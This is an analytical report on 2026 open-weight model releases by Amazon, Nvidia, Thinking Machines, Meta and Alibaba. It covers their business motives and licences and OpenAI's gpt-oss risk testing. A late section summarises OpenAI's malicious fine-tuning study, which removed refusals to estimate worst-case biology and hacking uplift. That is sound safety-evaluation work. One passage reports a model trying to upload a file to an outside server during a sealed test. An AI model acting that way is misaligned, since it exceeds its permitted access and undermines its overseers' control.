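| | Inkling | Nemotron 3 | Ergo | Mistral Large 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 975 billion; 276 billion | 30, 120 and 550 billion | 1.1 trillion | About 1 trillion |
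| Base checkpoint | – | Published for the two smaller sizes | Not among the listed downloads | – |
| Training data | Very brief description | Promised where Nvidia may redistribute it | Apparently withheld | – |
| Training recipe | – | Promised | – | – |
| Tools from the developer | Tinker, for fine-tuning | Training software | Packaged software for running the model | – |
| Licence | Apache 2.0 | Nvidia's own licences | Amazon's own licence | – |
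| Amazon's AI SWE test (%) | 51.3 (Inkling 2 Small) | 4.1 (Ultra) | 65.4 | 39.4 |

Amazon kept the test's tasks out of Ergo's training, but they resemble the work Amazon's engineers know best. On GDPval-AA, a public test of professional work, Mistral Large 4 scored 86.7 and Ergo 86.2. Amazon's own table shows five other open-weight models beating Ergo on that test, although Paul calls Ergo the best. Nemotron 3 Ultra's very low coding score may reflect a poor match with Amazon's set-up as well as real weakness. Either way, the score is weak evidence of the model's value to people who adapt it, since AI Singapore used Ultra successfully as a teacher model.

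### Which choices answer customers' requests

Amazon is the most explicit about its motives. When it introduced Ergo, Amazon (2026) said customers wanted open weights for control, whether to run the model on their own hardware or customise it with their own data. Peter DeSantis, who leads Amazon's work on models and chips, added that customers had asked for a competitive open model from an American supplier. Millward (2026), in *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity*, attributes this demand to concerns about security, regulation and continuity of supply.

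The next table separates the reasons that the companies or the press have given from those that only the companies' interests suggest.

| Choice | Reason | Source of the reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ergo's open weights | Customers want to decide where the model runs and how to adapt it | Amazon, citing customers |
| Ergo as an American alternative | Customers worry about security, regulation and supply | Amazon, citing customers |
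| Ergo's contracts for large hosts | Stops big cloud rivals from selling it on the same free terms as everyone else | Inference |
| Nemotron's three sizes | Cheap running, heavy workloads and highest accuracy | Nvidia, by type of work |
| Nemotron's base checkpoints | Model builders want to do their own instruction tuning | Inference |
| Inkling's open weights | Developers can fine-tune it as they wish | Press account of the launch |
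| Inkling's Apache licence | Fewer legal obstacles bring more customers to Tinker | Inference |
| Inkling-Small | Lower cost and shorter delays | Press account of the launch |

Amazon's statement is the clearest so far from a developer that customers' wishes led it to publish weights. It is also sales copy, and doesn't include how many customers asked or how much they spend. The timing partly supports it. Amazon spent 11 months building its training infrastructure, so the project was under way by the start of 2026, well before the withdrawal of Anthropic's models could have alarmed anyone, though the decision to publish the weights may have come later. Demand was certainly growing by then. Millward reports that open-weight models' share of the tokens passing through a gateway run by Databricks, a data company, rose from 7.3 per cent in July to 30.9 per cent in November.

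Many of the released models are too large for some potential users. Presidio, a New York technology contractor, has been testing models with fewer than 100 billion parameters and finds that they do a good deal of useful coding. It is giving about 50 of its heaviest AI users laptops powerful enough to run small models. Of the models in the table, only Nemotron Nano is small enough to run on such laptops. LeMagIT's *Amazon Ergo* (2026) predicts that customers will have trouble running Ergo on their own premises, and Cornelißen reports that even the smallest version needs eight of Nvidia's B200 chips or four of its newer GB300s.

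Retraining Ergo takes far more memory. Common training software needs about 16 bytes per parameter for full fine-tuning, or nearly 18 terabytes for Ergo, which would fill roughly a hundred B200s and leave no room for the data. A low-rank adapter needs much less, but few buyers could do what Cursor did with Kimi without renting a large cluster. Ergo's Hugging Face page also lists English as its only language, so a ministry looking for a base for a national model has little reason to start there.

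Amazon gives some customers earlier checkpoints, but of a closed model. Amazon (2025) announced Nova Forge, a service that lets companies add their own data early in the training of a model from its Nova family. According to eCommerceNews US, customers can start from several checkpoints and run the finished model on Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting models. Its customers include Reddit, Sony and Booking.com. Amazon therefore knows that some firms want to start before instruction tuning is complete, and it sells them that access. An Ergo base checkpoint on free terms would compete with Nova Forge, which may be why there isn't one.

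Nvidia and Palantir, which sells data software to governments, have offered to let US agencies keep the weights they produce. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, has complained that closed frontier models cost too much and leave customers unsure who owns what, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). Keeping the weights addresses the ownership complaint, because whatever the model learns from an agency's records stays with the agency, which could later take the files to another contractor. Customers who tune Gemini don't get that right. Whether the offer addresses the complaint about cost is harder to judge, because the agency will still need chips to run the model and software to connect it to its records. Nvidia and Palantir sell those, so they can presumably still make money if the agency keeps the weights.

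### How free weights earn money

Economists call two products complements when a lower price for one raises demand for the other, as with printers and ink. Model weights are useless without computing power, and most organisations also need help adapting them. A company that sells computing power or help with adaptation can therefore gain by giving weights away.

Hosting is the main product Amazon sells alongside the free weights. Bedrock charges $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens for Ergo. The rented eight-chip machine in the earlier example costs about as much per output token even at full load, and the buyer would also have to pay engineers. Many firms that value the right to run Ergo themselves will therefore find it cheaper to let Amazon do it, reassured that they could leave because the weights are free.

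Ergo also helps Amazon's chip business. On Bedrock, it runs on Trainium3, a processor that Amazon designed. TechCrunch, quoted in Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026), reports that Amazon optimised the model for its own chips. Amazon can therefore serve Ergo customers on Bedrock without buying more Nvidia processors. But Amazon also earns money from hosting other developers' models. eWeek's *Amazon Bedrock Adds 18 Open-Weight Models* describes an update that added models from Mistral, Google, Nvidia, Moonshot and Qwen, among others.

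Cornelißen found that Bedrock customers in Frankfurt or Zurich can use Ergo only through global routing, which may send their requests to data centres anywhere. A European hospital with strict data rules would have to run the weights itself or find a local host, and Amazon might earn nothing either way.

Nvidia is less exposed to that risk because it sells chips to most of the hosts. It can gain from Nemotron whether a customer runs it on Amazon, at a national computing centre or on its own hardware. Nemotron 3 Ultra is also optimised for NVFP4, Nvidia's format for storing each weight in about four bits, which the company's recent chips can process directly. HKU SPACE's *NVIDIA Nemotron 3 Ultra now available on Amazon SageMaker JumpStart*, a copy of an Amazon announcement, credits the format with making the model much faster and cheaper to host. Thinking Machines, which has a partnership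 with Nvidia, also supplies Inkling in NVFP4, according to Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines*. Nvidia also sells paid support for its AI software, which suits organisations that want help when a free model fails.

Thinking Machines has the narrowest business of the three. It launched Tinker on 1 October 2025 to fine-tune other developers' open-weight models on its own clusters, according to the encyclopedia article *Thinking Machines Lab*. Inkling gives Tinker a model that no other developer can discontinue and that the company's engineers know better than any rival's engineers do. But customers can take their weights elsewhere after training, so Tinker earns money from the fine-tuning but not necessarily from later use. For now, investors can cover any shortfall. Axios reports that the company raised $2 billion in 2025, about forty times the estimated cost of the chip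 time for Inkling's main training run.

### A model of the bargain

*Fine-Tuning Games* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2023) uses game theory to study how much the developer of a general-purpose model and the firm adapting it for one field will each invest. The game has three steps and two players, a generalist (G) who builds the model and a specialist (D) who adapts it.

1. G and D agree that G will receive a share δ of the revenue, between 0 and 1.
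2. G brings the model to performance level α₀, at a cost of φ₀(α₀).
3. D raises performance to α₁, at a cost of φ₁(α₁; α₀).

If r(α₁) is the revenue that the finished product earns, the two players' profits are

U_G = δ × r(α₁) − φ₀(α₀)

U_D = (1 − δ) × r(α₁) − φ₁(α₁; α₀).

In the simplest version, revenue equals performance and each further improvement costs more than the one before, with φ₀ = c₀α₀² and φ₁ = c₁(α₁ − α₀)². The constants c₀ and c₁ measure how expensive improvement is for each player. D keeps improving the model until one more unit costs as much as D's share of the revenue it brings, which happens when 2c₁(α₁ − α₀) = 1 − δ. G stops when 2c₀α₀ = δ. Therefore

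α₀ = δ/(2c₀) and α₁ = δ/(2c₀) + (1 − δ)/(2c₁).

Suppose c₀ = 1/72 and c₁ = 1/36, so improvement costs the specialist twice as much, with revenue measured in millions of dollars.

| G's share (δ) | G's performance level (α₀) | Final performance and revenue (α₁) | G's profit | D's profit | Joint profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 18 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| 1/3 | 12 | 24 | 6 | 12 | 18 |
| 2/3 | 24 | 30 | 12 | 9 | 21 |
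| 1 | 36 | 36 | 18 | 0 | 18 |

A specialist (D) who could dictate the terms would still give the generalist (G) a third of the revenue. This would leave D with $12 million. If D kept everything, G would build nothing and D would be left with $9 million. Joint profit is highest when G receives two-thirds. When G's share is between a third and the whole, neither player can gain unless the other loses, so they bargain within that range.

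Laufer and colleagues then consider many specialists, each in a different field, and divide them into three types. Contributors improve the model before they sell it, free-riders sell it as it is, and abstainers don't use it. A specialist's type depends mostly on whether its share of revenue from the unimproved model would cover its fixed costs, and whether a small improvement would bring in more than it costs. A specialist that meets both conditions contributes, one that meets only the first free-rides, and one that meets neither abstains. If it meets only the second, its type depends on whether some larger investment would make the product profitable.

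### How well the model fits these companies

The three types are easy to find. By 3 December, two days after the release, nine providers were selling access to Ergo, according to ModelIndex.ai's *Amazon Ergo API Pricing & Speed* (2026). The eight besides Amazon are free-riders in this sense if they sell the model unchanged, as seems likely. AI Singapore contributed when it adapted Nemotron. Its work on Burmese illustrates the uncertain case, because the original model was useless in that language without a substantial investment, and a government with less money would have abstained.

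The classification also helps to explain what the companies sell alongside their weights. Amazon offers hosting with Ergo. Hosting removes most of the fixed cost of using a model, so it turns abstainers into free-riders. Thinking Machines offers a fine-tuning service with Inkling, which leads free-riders to become contributors by making it cheaper to improve the model.

The simple version's formula for α₁ implies that the specialist adds the same amount however good the model already is. This fits badly with AI Singapore's results, which improved Nemotron Super far more in Tamil, where the model was weak, than in Indonesian, where it was already strong. Laufer and colleagues drop this assumption in the more general part of their analysis.

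The bargaining is the hardest part of the game to find in practice. In the game, the players agree on the split before anyone invests, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. But Thinking Machines had already paid for Inkling when users first saw its licence, and a specialist who dislikes the terms of one release can use another or keep the weights it already has. Inkling's licence sets δ, the generalist's share, at zero for everyone, and Ergo's does so for everyone except large hosts. In the simple model, a generalist with a share of zero invests nothing, yet both companies spent heavily.

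### Whether free weights discourage investment

Critics of open releases can argue that if anyone may copy a model, competition will push its price down to the cost of running it, and nobody will earn enough to pay for training the next one. A host that hasn't paid for research can always undercut one that has, because it has no research costs to recover. Ergo's first days offer some support for this argument, as the hosting company InferenceNet was already selling it for $2.70 per million output tokens, a tenth less than Amazon.

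The generalist may instead earn its return by selling chips or hosting. Laufer and colleagues leave such income out, but it can be added with one term. Suppose that G also earns a profit, m, on chips or hosting for each dollar of D's revenue, and that D would otherwise have bought the same computing from someone else. G now invests until 2c₀α₀ = δ + m. If the weights are free and m is one-third, G again brings the model to a performance level of 12. D keeps all its revenue, so it has a stronger incentive to improve the product and raises performance to 30. G earns $8 million and D $21 million, compared with $6 million and $12 million when G takes a third of the revenue and sells nothing else. Part of the gain comes at the expense of the chipmaker or host that lost the business.

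The reply works only if the free model brings in sales the company would not otherwise have made. Nvidia's chips also run Kimi, and Bedrock hosts other developers' open models, so a customer who switches from one of those to Nemotron or Ergo may add little to either company's income. The stronger motive may be to enlarge the whole market for models that customers run themselves or rent from a host of their choice. That would also make Nvidia less dependent on a few large developers of closed models, some of which use other companies' chips. Amazon's contract requirement for large hosts is meant more narrowly to keep business from going to its biggest competitors.

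Sales of complementary products also justify building a good model more easily than building the best one. A company that mainly wants to fill its data centres can stop improving its model once customers find it good enough, but one that makes its money selling access to a model has to keep it ahead of those that others give away. DeSantis concedes that Ergo is "not quite as good as the latest-generation closed-weight models", and on Amazon's own coding test it scored 65.4 per cent, compared with 85.3 for Claude Opus 5.5.

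Thinking Machines has less other business to support its open models than Nvidia or Amazon. By December it had published at least one successor, Inkling 2 Small, but Axios notes that the rest of its models need not be open. Its founder, Mira Murati, was at OpenAI in 2019 when the company held back the full version of its GPT-2 model for fear of misuse. If Tinker's income doesn't cover the cost of the next large model, Murati will have a commercial reason to keep that model closed. A large complementary business doesn't guarantee openness either, since Meta and Alibaba have both become less open.

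## Meta and Alibaba hold back their strongest models

Many of the buyers Amazon and Nvidia now court first built on Meta's Llama or Alibaba's Qwen. Llama is still the most common foundation for national models, and Alibaba counts more than 300,000 models that others have built from Qwen, according to Fortune (2026). In 2026 both companies launched flagship models without letting others download them. Each then released the weights of a very large model but limited its commercial use, and Alibaba has since kept the weights of its next flagship private.

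| Date | Release | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Llama 4 (Meta) | Published under Meta's own licence |
| September 2025 | Qwen3-Max (Alibaba) | Withheld |
| February 2026 | Qwen3.5, up to 397 billion parameters (Alibaba) | Published |
| April 2026 | Muse Spark (Meta) | Withheld |
| April 2026 | Qwen3.6, 27 and 35 billion (Alibaba) | Published, but not those of the stronger Qwen3.6-Plus |
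| August 2026 | Muse Glimmer, 30 billion (Meta) | Published |
| August 2026 | Qwen3.8-Max, 2.4 trillion (Alibaba) | Published under a restricted licence |
| October 2026 | Muse Spark Open, 816 billion (Meta) | Published under a restricted licence |
| November 2026 | Qwen4-Max, 2.4 trillion (Alibaba) | Withheld |
| December 2026 | Qwen4-35B-A3B, 35 billion (Alibaba) | Published under Apache 2.0 |

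### Meta from Llama to Muse Spark

Meta offered the first Llama only to researchers, in February 2023, and copies soon leaked. That July it published Llama 2 for commercial use. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, gave the company's reasons a year later in a letter called *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. He wrote that Meta had resented Apple's control over its phone apps and did not want to depend on another company's AI. If Llama became the standard, outsiders would improve the tools around it. Meta also lost no sales by giving the weights away, because it did not sell access to models. Zuckerberg added that company heads and government officials often told him they wanted to train their own models and avoid being tied to one supplier.

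Meta never used a standard open-source licence for Llama. The *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024), which is typical, requires any company with more than 700 million monthly users at the model's release to ask Meta for permission, so Google could not use the model without Meta's approval. Meta also withheld the image-reading versions of Llama 3.2 from people and companies based in the European Union.

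Llama 4 disappointed many developers. Meta had advertised the model's high rank on LMArena, a public ranking based on users' votes, but it had entered an experimental version that people could not download. Intelligibberish, an anonymous website hostile to Meta's later change of course, calls the model "widely considered a dud". In the summer of 2025 Meta set up a division called Superintelligence Labs, and Zuckerberg wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it released openly.

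Meta released the division's first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026 without downloadable weights. According to *Life After Llama*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, it led on some health and image benchmarks but was weaker at coding. Meta called the current version "not suitable for open sourcing", though AlgeriaTech's *The Company That Championed Open Source Just Changed Course* quotes the company's "hope to open-source future versions".

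In tests of Muse Spark without safeguards, Meta "could not rule out" high risk in chemistry and biology, but it did not conclude that the model had reached that level. Meta defines high risk as the point where a model's capabilities could contribute substantially to a catastrophic threat. With safeguards, it rated the remaining risk moderate or lower, but only for a chat service inside its own app. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* judges the risk acceptable for use within Meta AI, the company's assistant. Meta can screen requests and suspend accounts there, but it could do neither to someone running a downloaded copy. The tests therefore gave Meta a respectable reason to keep the weights, whatever its other reasons were.

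### What Meta has opened since

Meta began publishing language models again sixteen months after Llama 4. SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026) dates the first release to 10 August, and Sunil's *Meta to release new AI model's weights* (2026) presents it as part of Zuckerberg's renewed commitment to open source. Meta designed Glimmer for agents that run on the user's own machine, reasoning that software that manages a person's schedule and files needs deep access to private information.

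Two months later Meta published a version of the model it had held back. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model that uses 42 billion of its 816 billion parameters on each token. It can run on two Apple desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each. At two bytes per parameter the weights would take up 1.6 terabytes, more than the two computers hold together, so the desktop version must be compressed to ten bits per parameter or fewer. Full fine-tuning would need much more memory, about 13 terabytes at 16 bytes per parameter.

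Muse Spark Open's licence has "limited commercial terms" that let "many developers" use the model for free, which implies that others must negotiate or pay. The headline of Chen (2026), *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*, sums up the change fairly. Muse Spark Open may not be Meta's best model. The artwork file for the announcement is labelled Muse Spark 1.2, and Meta's developer site also lists a Muse Spark 1.3.

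Meta gave the open version extra safety training and reports that it met the thresholds in the company's risk framework. This only partly addresses the concern from April, because fine-tuning can undo safety training. Meta did not explain in its announcement whether the open model has less information about dangerous chemistry and biology than Meta feared the original had, or whether the company has become more confident that training can contain that information.

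### Alibaba's small open models and closed flagships

Alibaba has published Qwen models since 2023 but long reserved its Max series for API customers, as Yicai Global's *Alibaba Will Make Max AI Model Open Source for First Time* explains. Alibaba was already selling Qwen2.5-Max without open weights in January 2025, although the newsletter AI Central calls Qwen3-Max, from that September, the first major Qwen model without them. In 2026, Alibaba also closed at least one line of models that had been open.

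In February Alibaba published a Qwen3.5 model with 397 billion parameters, according to Qwen's release log. In the spring it launched three closed models within three days, including Qwen3.6-Plus and Qwen3.5-Omni, which handles several kinds of media and whose predecessor had been open. The largest open Qwen3.6 model had only 35 billion parameters. AI Central reports that Alibaba promised to keep publishing models in "developer-friendly sizes". *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*, from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Alibaba had also begun charging for Qwen Code, its programming tool.

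Alibaba changed course shortly after the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July. On 3 August it put Qwen3.8-Max on sale and promised to release the weights the following week (Zhang, 2026, *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models*). Alibaba released them late on 12 August, the first weights from the Max series, according to *阿里正式开放Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B模型权重* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Qwen reports that the model scored 56.6 per cent on DeepSWE, a coding test, compared with 21.6 per cent for the closed Qwen3.7-Max.

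Qwen's release notes do not link the decision to the conference. The dates also fit the release of Moonshot's Kimi K3, which is at least as plausible a cause. Kimi K3 gave developers an even larger open model in July, and Alibaba would have struggled to charge for a closed rival that was no better.

Alibaba's downloadable model lacks some features of the hosted version it sells. The downloadable model takes only text and must reason at length before every answer, while the hosted version also accepts images, can skip the reasoning and has built-in tools. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* lists the million-token context window among the missing features, but according to Qwen's documentation, users can extend the downloaded model's context window to that length.

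Alibaba's Max series stayed open-weight for three months. On 16 November the company launched Qwen4-Max without its weights and promised smaller versions soon, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026). TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) reported one of these on 4 December. It uses about 3 billion parameters for each token, and people can run it with ordinary desktop software.

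### The remaining base checkpoints

The newest flagships are less useful than older releases to developers who want to do their own instruction tuning. Meta published base checkpoints for every size of Llama 3.1, up to 405 billion parameters, and for both Llama 4 models. Its announcement of Muse Spark Open mentions the finished model but no base checkpoint.

In 2025, Alibaba published Qwen3 base checkpoints for the dense models up to 14 billion parameters and for a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. It did not publish one for Qwen3-32B, so AI Singapore had to adapt the finished version. The Qwen3.8-Max download is also a finished model. Qwen's log lists the smaller models released since Qwen3.5 only by size, so it is unclear from the log how many also have a base version.

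### Why the companies closed and reopened

Revenue explains the timing of Meta's change well. Zuckerberg's argument that open weights cost Meta no sales held only while Meta had no model to sell. When Muse Spark launched, Meta was already testing a paid API with a few partners, and AlgeriaTech puts Meta's planned capital spending for 2026 at $115 billion to $135 billion. Muse Spark 1.1 then became the first model on the public API, at a fraction of its closest rivals' prices. *Meta Sparks A Price War*, another DeepLearning.AI article, observes that Meta can subsidise its models with advertising income. That income also makes it easier for Meta to give a model away, as it did in October even though it was already selling access.

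AI Productivity's *Alibaba Pivots Away from Open-Source AI to Focus on Revenue* relays a Financial Times report that Alibaba was reconsidering open releases to earn more from AI. The licences are better evidence because they show which users Alibaba wants to charge. Qwen3.8-Max's licence has the same display rule for very successful products as Kimi K2.5's. Companies that host models for others or sell an "AI work assistant" also need a separate licence once their revenue passes $50 million in twelve months, according to eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits*.

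Alibaba dropped the revenue threshold for another open model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. Its licence requires every company that rents out models or sells a work assistant to get permission before any commercial use, and gives Alibaba's own Qoder and QwenWork as examples of work assistants. A company like Cursor could not have sold a coding tool built on this model without permission. A bank that fine-tunes the model for its own staff does not need permission. Affiliates count too, so a telecoms group with a division that rents out models would need a licence to sell even an unrelated product built on Flash-Next. These terms are good evidence that Alibaba worries about rivals building on its work, and they do not affect most adopters.

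Safety explains less of Alibaba's policy than of Meta's. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) reports that Alibaba removed training data meant to improve attack skills, kept data on defending software, and added training against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. *Alibaba Says Qwen4-Max Outscored Claude and Kimi in Coding Tests* (EconoTimes, 2026) links the extra protections to concern about open-weight models and cybersecurity. Neither article quotes Alibaba saying it withheld the weights because of that concern, and Alibaba had sold closed Max models long before it announced these measures.

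Government pressure is the least supported explanation for why Meta and Alibaba hold back their strongest models. The US order of June 2026 affected Anthropic and came two months after Meta had closed Muse Spark. Four months after the order, Meta opened a version of Spark. Beijing's draft export controls may affect later Qwen releases, but they can't explain why Alibaba kept the Max series closed from the start.

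### What adopters keep and lose when a family closes

An adopter keeps its copies, its fine-tuned versions and its rights under the old licence as long as it obeys the terms. The documentation may also stay available. Meta's developer site still had documentation for Llama 3 and Llama 4 after the Muse models appeared. People also keep using old models for a long time. Fortune reports that Meta's models were downloaded 227 million times in 2026 by mid-August, when Muse Glimmer was only days old. Some of those downloads were probably of Meta's open models for images and speech, but many must have been of Llama.

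Security fixes are harder to replace. A developer can't patch a file of weights the way Microsoft patches Windows, so it usually corrects a fault by training a new version. If the new version is closed, the adopter has to retrain the old one or contain the fault with other software. Stan reports that in October Cohere, a Canadian company that sells competing models to businesses, said Qwen3.8-Flash-Next had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a test in a sealed environment. An adopter could block such connections without Alibaba's help. Removing the tendency from the model would take more work, and someone would have to check that it was gone.

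Programs that run open models, such as vLLM and llama.cpp, support many developers' models, so their maintainers can keep fixing security holes after one developer stops publishing. But the maintainers have less reason to keep supporting a design that few people still use. Volunteers who make compressed copies, adapters and training recipes for popular models also tend to follow the newest ones, so an adopter who keeps an older model gradually has to do more of this work alone.

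Most obviously, adopters miss out on newer abilities. Qwen4-Max scored 75.7 per cent on the same version of DeepSWE, 19 points more than the best downloadable Max model, though both scores come from Alibaba. Llama 3.1's training text ends in December 2023. A ministry can add later text through continued pretraining, but adding the skills of a modern coding agent takes far more computation, as Cursor's work on Kimi showed. Switching to another model family is usually cheaper, though it means retraining any adapters.

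### Whether demand keeps releases open

Meta is the harder case to reconcile with the view that governments and firms can keep a developer releasing open weights by building on its models. Llama was the most common base for national projects, and Zuckerberg had cited officials' wishes as a reason to publish it. Yet Meta offered these users no new language model for sixteen months. They had paid nothing for Llama, so Meta lost no sales when it stopped, and they could only switch to other models, as AI Singapore did before Muse Spark existed.

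Alibaba's record supports the narrower claim that demand encourages it to publish mid-sized models. It published new models of 27 to 35 billion parameters in April, August and December 2026, whether or not its flagship at the time was open. Qwen credits "direct community feedback" with shaping Qwen3.6 and introduces the open Qwen3.8 models by mentioning how widely developers had adopted their predecessors. Most of the models that SEA-LION was built from were about this size or smaller. But publishing such models costs Alibaba little in lost API sales and attracts developers who may later pay for Max, so it would have good reason to publish them even if no government had asked.

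Adopters want open weights for the flagship models, which conflicts with Alibaba's business of selling access to them. Qwen had more downloads than any other open-weight family when Alibaba closed Qwen4-Max, according to a Bloomberg report cited by EconoTimes, so demand alone was not enough to keep that model open. Competition from other open developers fits the August release better than demand does, and a government can add to that competition by paying for its own open models or by being ready to switch to another developer's.

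## OpenAI's gpt-oss and the test of what a malicious fine-tuner could gain

Meta withheld the weights of Muse Spark in April 2026 after tests in which it could not rule out high risk in chemistry and biology. OpenAI had faced a similar choice eight months earlier, and released its gpt-oss models in August 2025. Before the release, its researchers fine-tuned the larger model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking, and measured how much more capable it had become. They concluded that the release would add little to what wrongdoers could already get. This judgement about marginal risk depends heavily on what one thinks was already available to them.

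### Marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, define marginal risk as the extra risk that open models bring compared with older technology, closed models or some other reference point. In symbols,

M = R₁ − R₀,

where R₁ is the risk of a certain kind of misuse once the model is public and R₀ is the risk without it. Nobody can measure either quantity precisely, but the subtraction guards against a common mistake. A language model may describe a dangerous pathogen accurately, yet the same facts may be a web search away. Kapoor and colleagues cite two early studies in which language models gave people no significantly better access to such information than the internet did.

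R₀ can also stand for a world in which the developer sells the same model through an API. The analyst then has to assess how well the API's safeguards work instead of assuming that a closed model is safe.

The framework asks six questions about each kind of misuse:

1. What is the threat, who would carry it out, and with what resources?
2. How large is the risk already, without open models?
3. What defences already exist?
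4. What evidence is there that open models add to the risk, given those defences?
5. How easily could defenders adapt?
6. What does the analysis assume, and what is uncertain?

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing to bioweapons, against these questions and found six of them incomplete. They also assessed two cases themselves. They judged the marginal risk considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because abusers were already using open image models to make them and the defences were weak. They judged it low for automated searches for software vulnerabilities, because attackers already had good tools, there was no evidence that any had succeeded with open language models, and defenders could use the same models. This second judgement dates from February 2024 and assumes that better models would not dramatically change the balance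 between attack and defence.

Several of the 25 authors worked at organisations that publish or host open models, including Meta and Hugging Face, but they acknowledge that the framework cannot settle whether to release a model, because it does not weigh the benefits against the risk or account for the downsides of withholding the model. A health ministry's reasons for wanting a model it can run on its own machines would therefore not affect the result, however strong they were.

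### What OpenAI released

gpt-oss comes in two sizes. The larger model uses 5.1 billion of its 117 billion parameters on each token, and the smaller uses 3.6 billion of 21 billion. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), compression to about four bits for most weights lets the larger one fit on a single 80-gigabyte processor and the smaller one run in 16 gigabytes of memory. Both handle only text, and both carry the Apache 2.0 licence together with a usage policy.

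OpenAI published only finished reasoning models, with no base checkpoint. An organisation that wants to do its own instruction tuning, as AI Singapore did with Nemotron, would have to start from a model that already has the behaviour OpenAI trained into it. The models also perform unevenly across languages. On a general-knowledge test professionally translated into 14 languages, the larger model averaged 81.3 per cent at its highest reasoning setting, with 84.3 in Indonesian but only 62.4 in Yoruba.

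### How the researchers played the attacker

Developers often judge the safety of an open release by how often the model refuses harmful requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) object that refusal rates describe only the published version, which a determined attacker will change. They propose changing the model themselves before an attacker does, a method they call malicious fine-tuning.

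The team, all at OpenAI, imagined an attacker with engineering skill, specialist data and a computing budget of millions of dollars. This attacker could retrain gpt-oss extensively but could not build an equally good model from scratch. The researchers then retrained the larger gpt-oss model themselves, using OpenAI's best in-house methods. They removed its refusals and separately tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They did not release the resulting models.

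To estimate marginal risk, OpenAI compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with three open-weight models from China (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with its closed model o3. For biology, it used a version of o3 without refusals, to represent what an attacker might extract from a closed model by getting around its safeguards.

The threshold was the High level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its internal rulebook for severe risks. A model reaches High in biology if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual uplift" towards creating a known biological threat. "Counterfactual" means compared with what the novices could do without the model, so the definition already includes marginal risk. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below High in both fields. If the retrained gpt-oss did no better than o3, it was presumably below High as well.

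### What the retrained model could do

The table gives the results for the retrained models. OpenAI did not run the Chinese models on the hacking tests.

| Test | Compared with o3 | Compared with the open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that experts rarely write down | One point higher | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
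| Long answers about biological threats | Lower | Equal to all three, within the margin of error |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Lower | Clearly higher |
| Four outside biology tests, on average | About equal | 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 with web access |
| Professional-level hacking puzzles | Lower | – |
| Attacks on simulated networks, without hints | Both scored zero | – |

The long-answer test shows most clearly how little refusal training protects an open model. The published gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer. After Wallace and colleagues retrained it to remove nearly all refusals, it scored higher than the human experts, who got about 20 per cent. The retraining did not lower its marks on general science questions. The retrained model still did worse than human experts at debugging protocols.

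Retraining improved the model's hacking much less. The original gpt-oss had never refused those tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and the small gain on professional puzzles was within the margin of error. Most failures came from managing time badly, misusing tools and abandoning promising approaches, which had little to do with security. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve three-quarters of them. They thought needing so many attempts would probably deter someone trying to stay hidden on a live system.

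OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the retrained model did not reach High in either field. Wallace and colleagues add that the release might contribute a small amount of new biological capability but would not significantly advance the frontier. On three of the four internal biology tests, at least one Chinese model scored close to the retrained gpt-oss without any retraining.

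The exception was the test built on protocols that biologists had written from their own laboratory practice and that were not online. Even the unmodified gpt-oss clearly beat the Chinese models on this test. It is probably the test least affected by memorised answers, so its result deserves extra weight. However, nobody had retrained the Chinese models, so the comparison must understate what an attacker could do with them.

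The other weak point is the comparison with o3. Less than three weeks before the release, OpenAI had launched ChatGPT Agent, a closed product it treated as High in biology. The line between safe and unsafe therefore lay somewhere between o3 and ChatGPT Agent. The retrained gpt-oss roughly matched o3 on the outside biology tests, which put it below the line, but not by a wide margin.

The Centre for Future Generations' *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy* complains that OpenAI applied its own framework without external oversight. This is fair about the decision to release but less fair about the evidence, because SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, helped run the four outside tests, other experts commented on the method, and OpenAI lists the recommendations it rejected as well as those it adopted. The think tank's other complaint, that DeepSeek and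 Alibaba released comparable models without presenting equivalent tests, is harder to answer. As Özcan and colleagues put it, one company can freely publish a model that another considers too dangerous to release. Such testing is still voluntary, although Anthropic has called for it to be mandatory.

### What such a test cannot show

Wallace and colleagues tested gpt-oss with the best methods OpenAI had in the summer of 2025. Because the release is permanent, anyone who still has the weights can also apply methods invented since then, which the test could not cover. Cursor's work on Kimi K2.5 shows how much later training can add, at least for a firm with a narrow aim and a lot of computing power.

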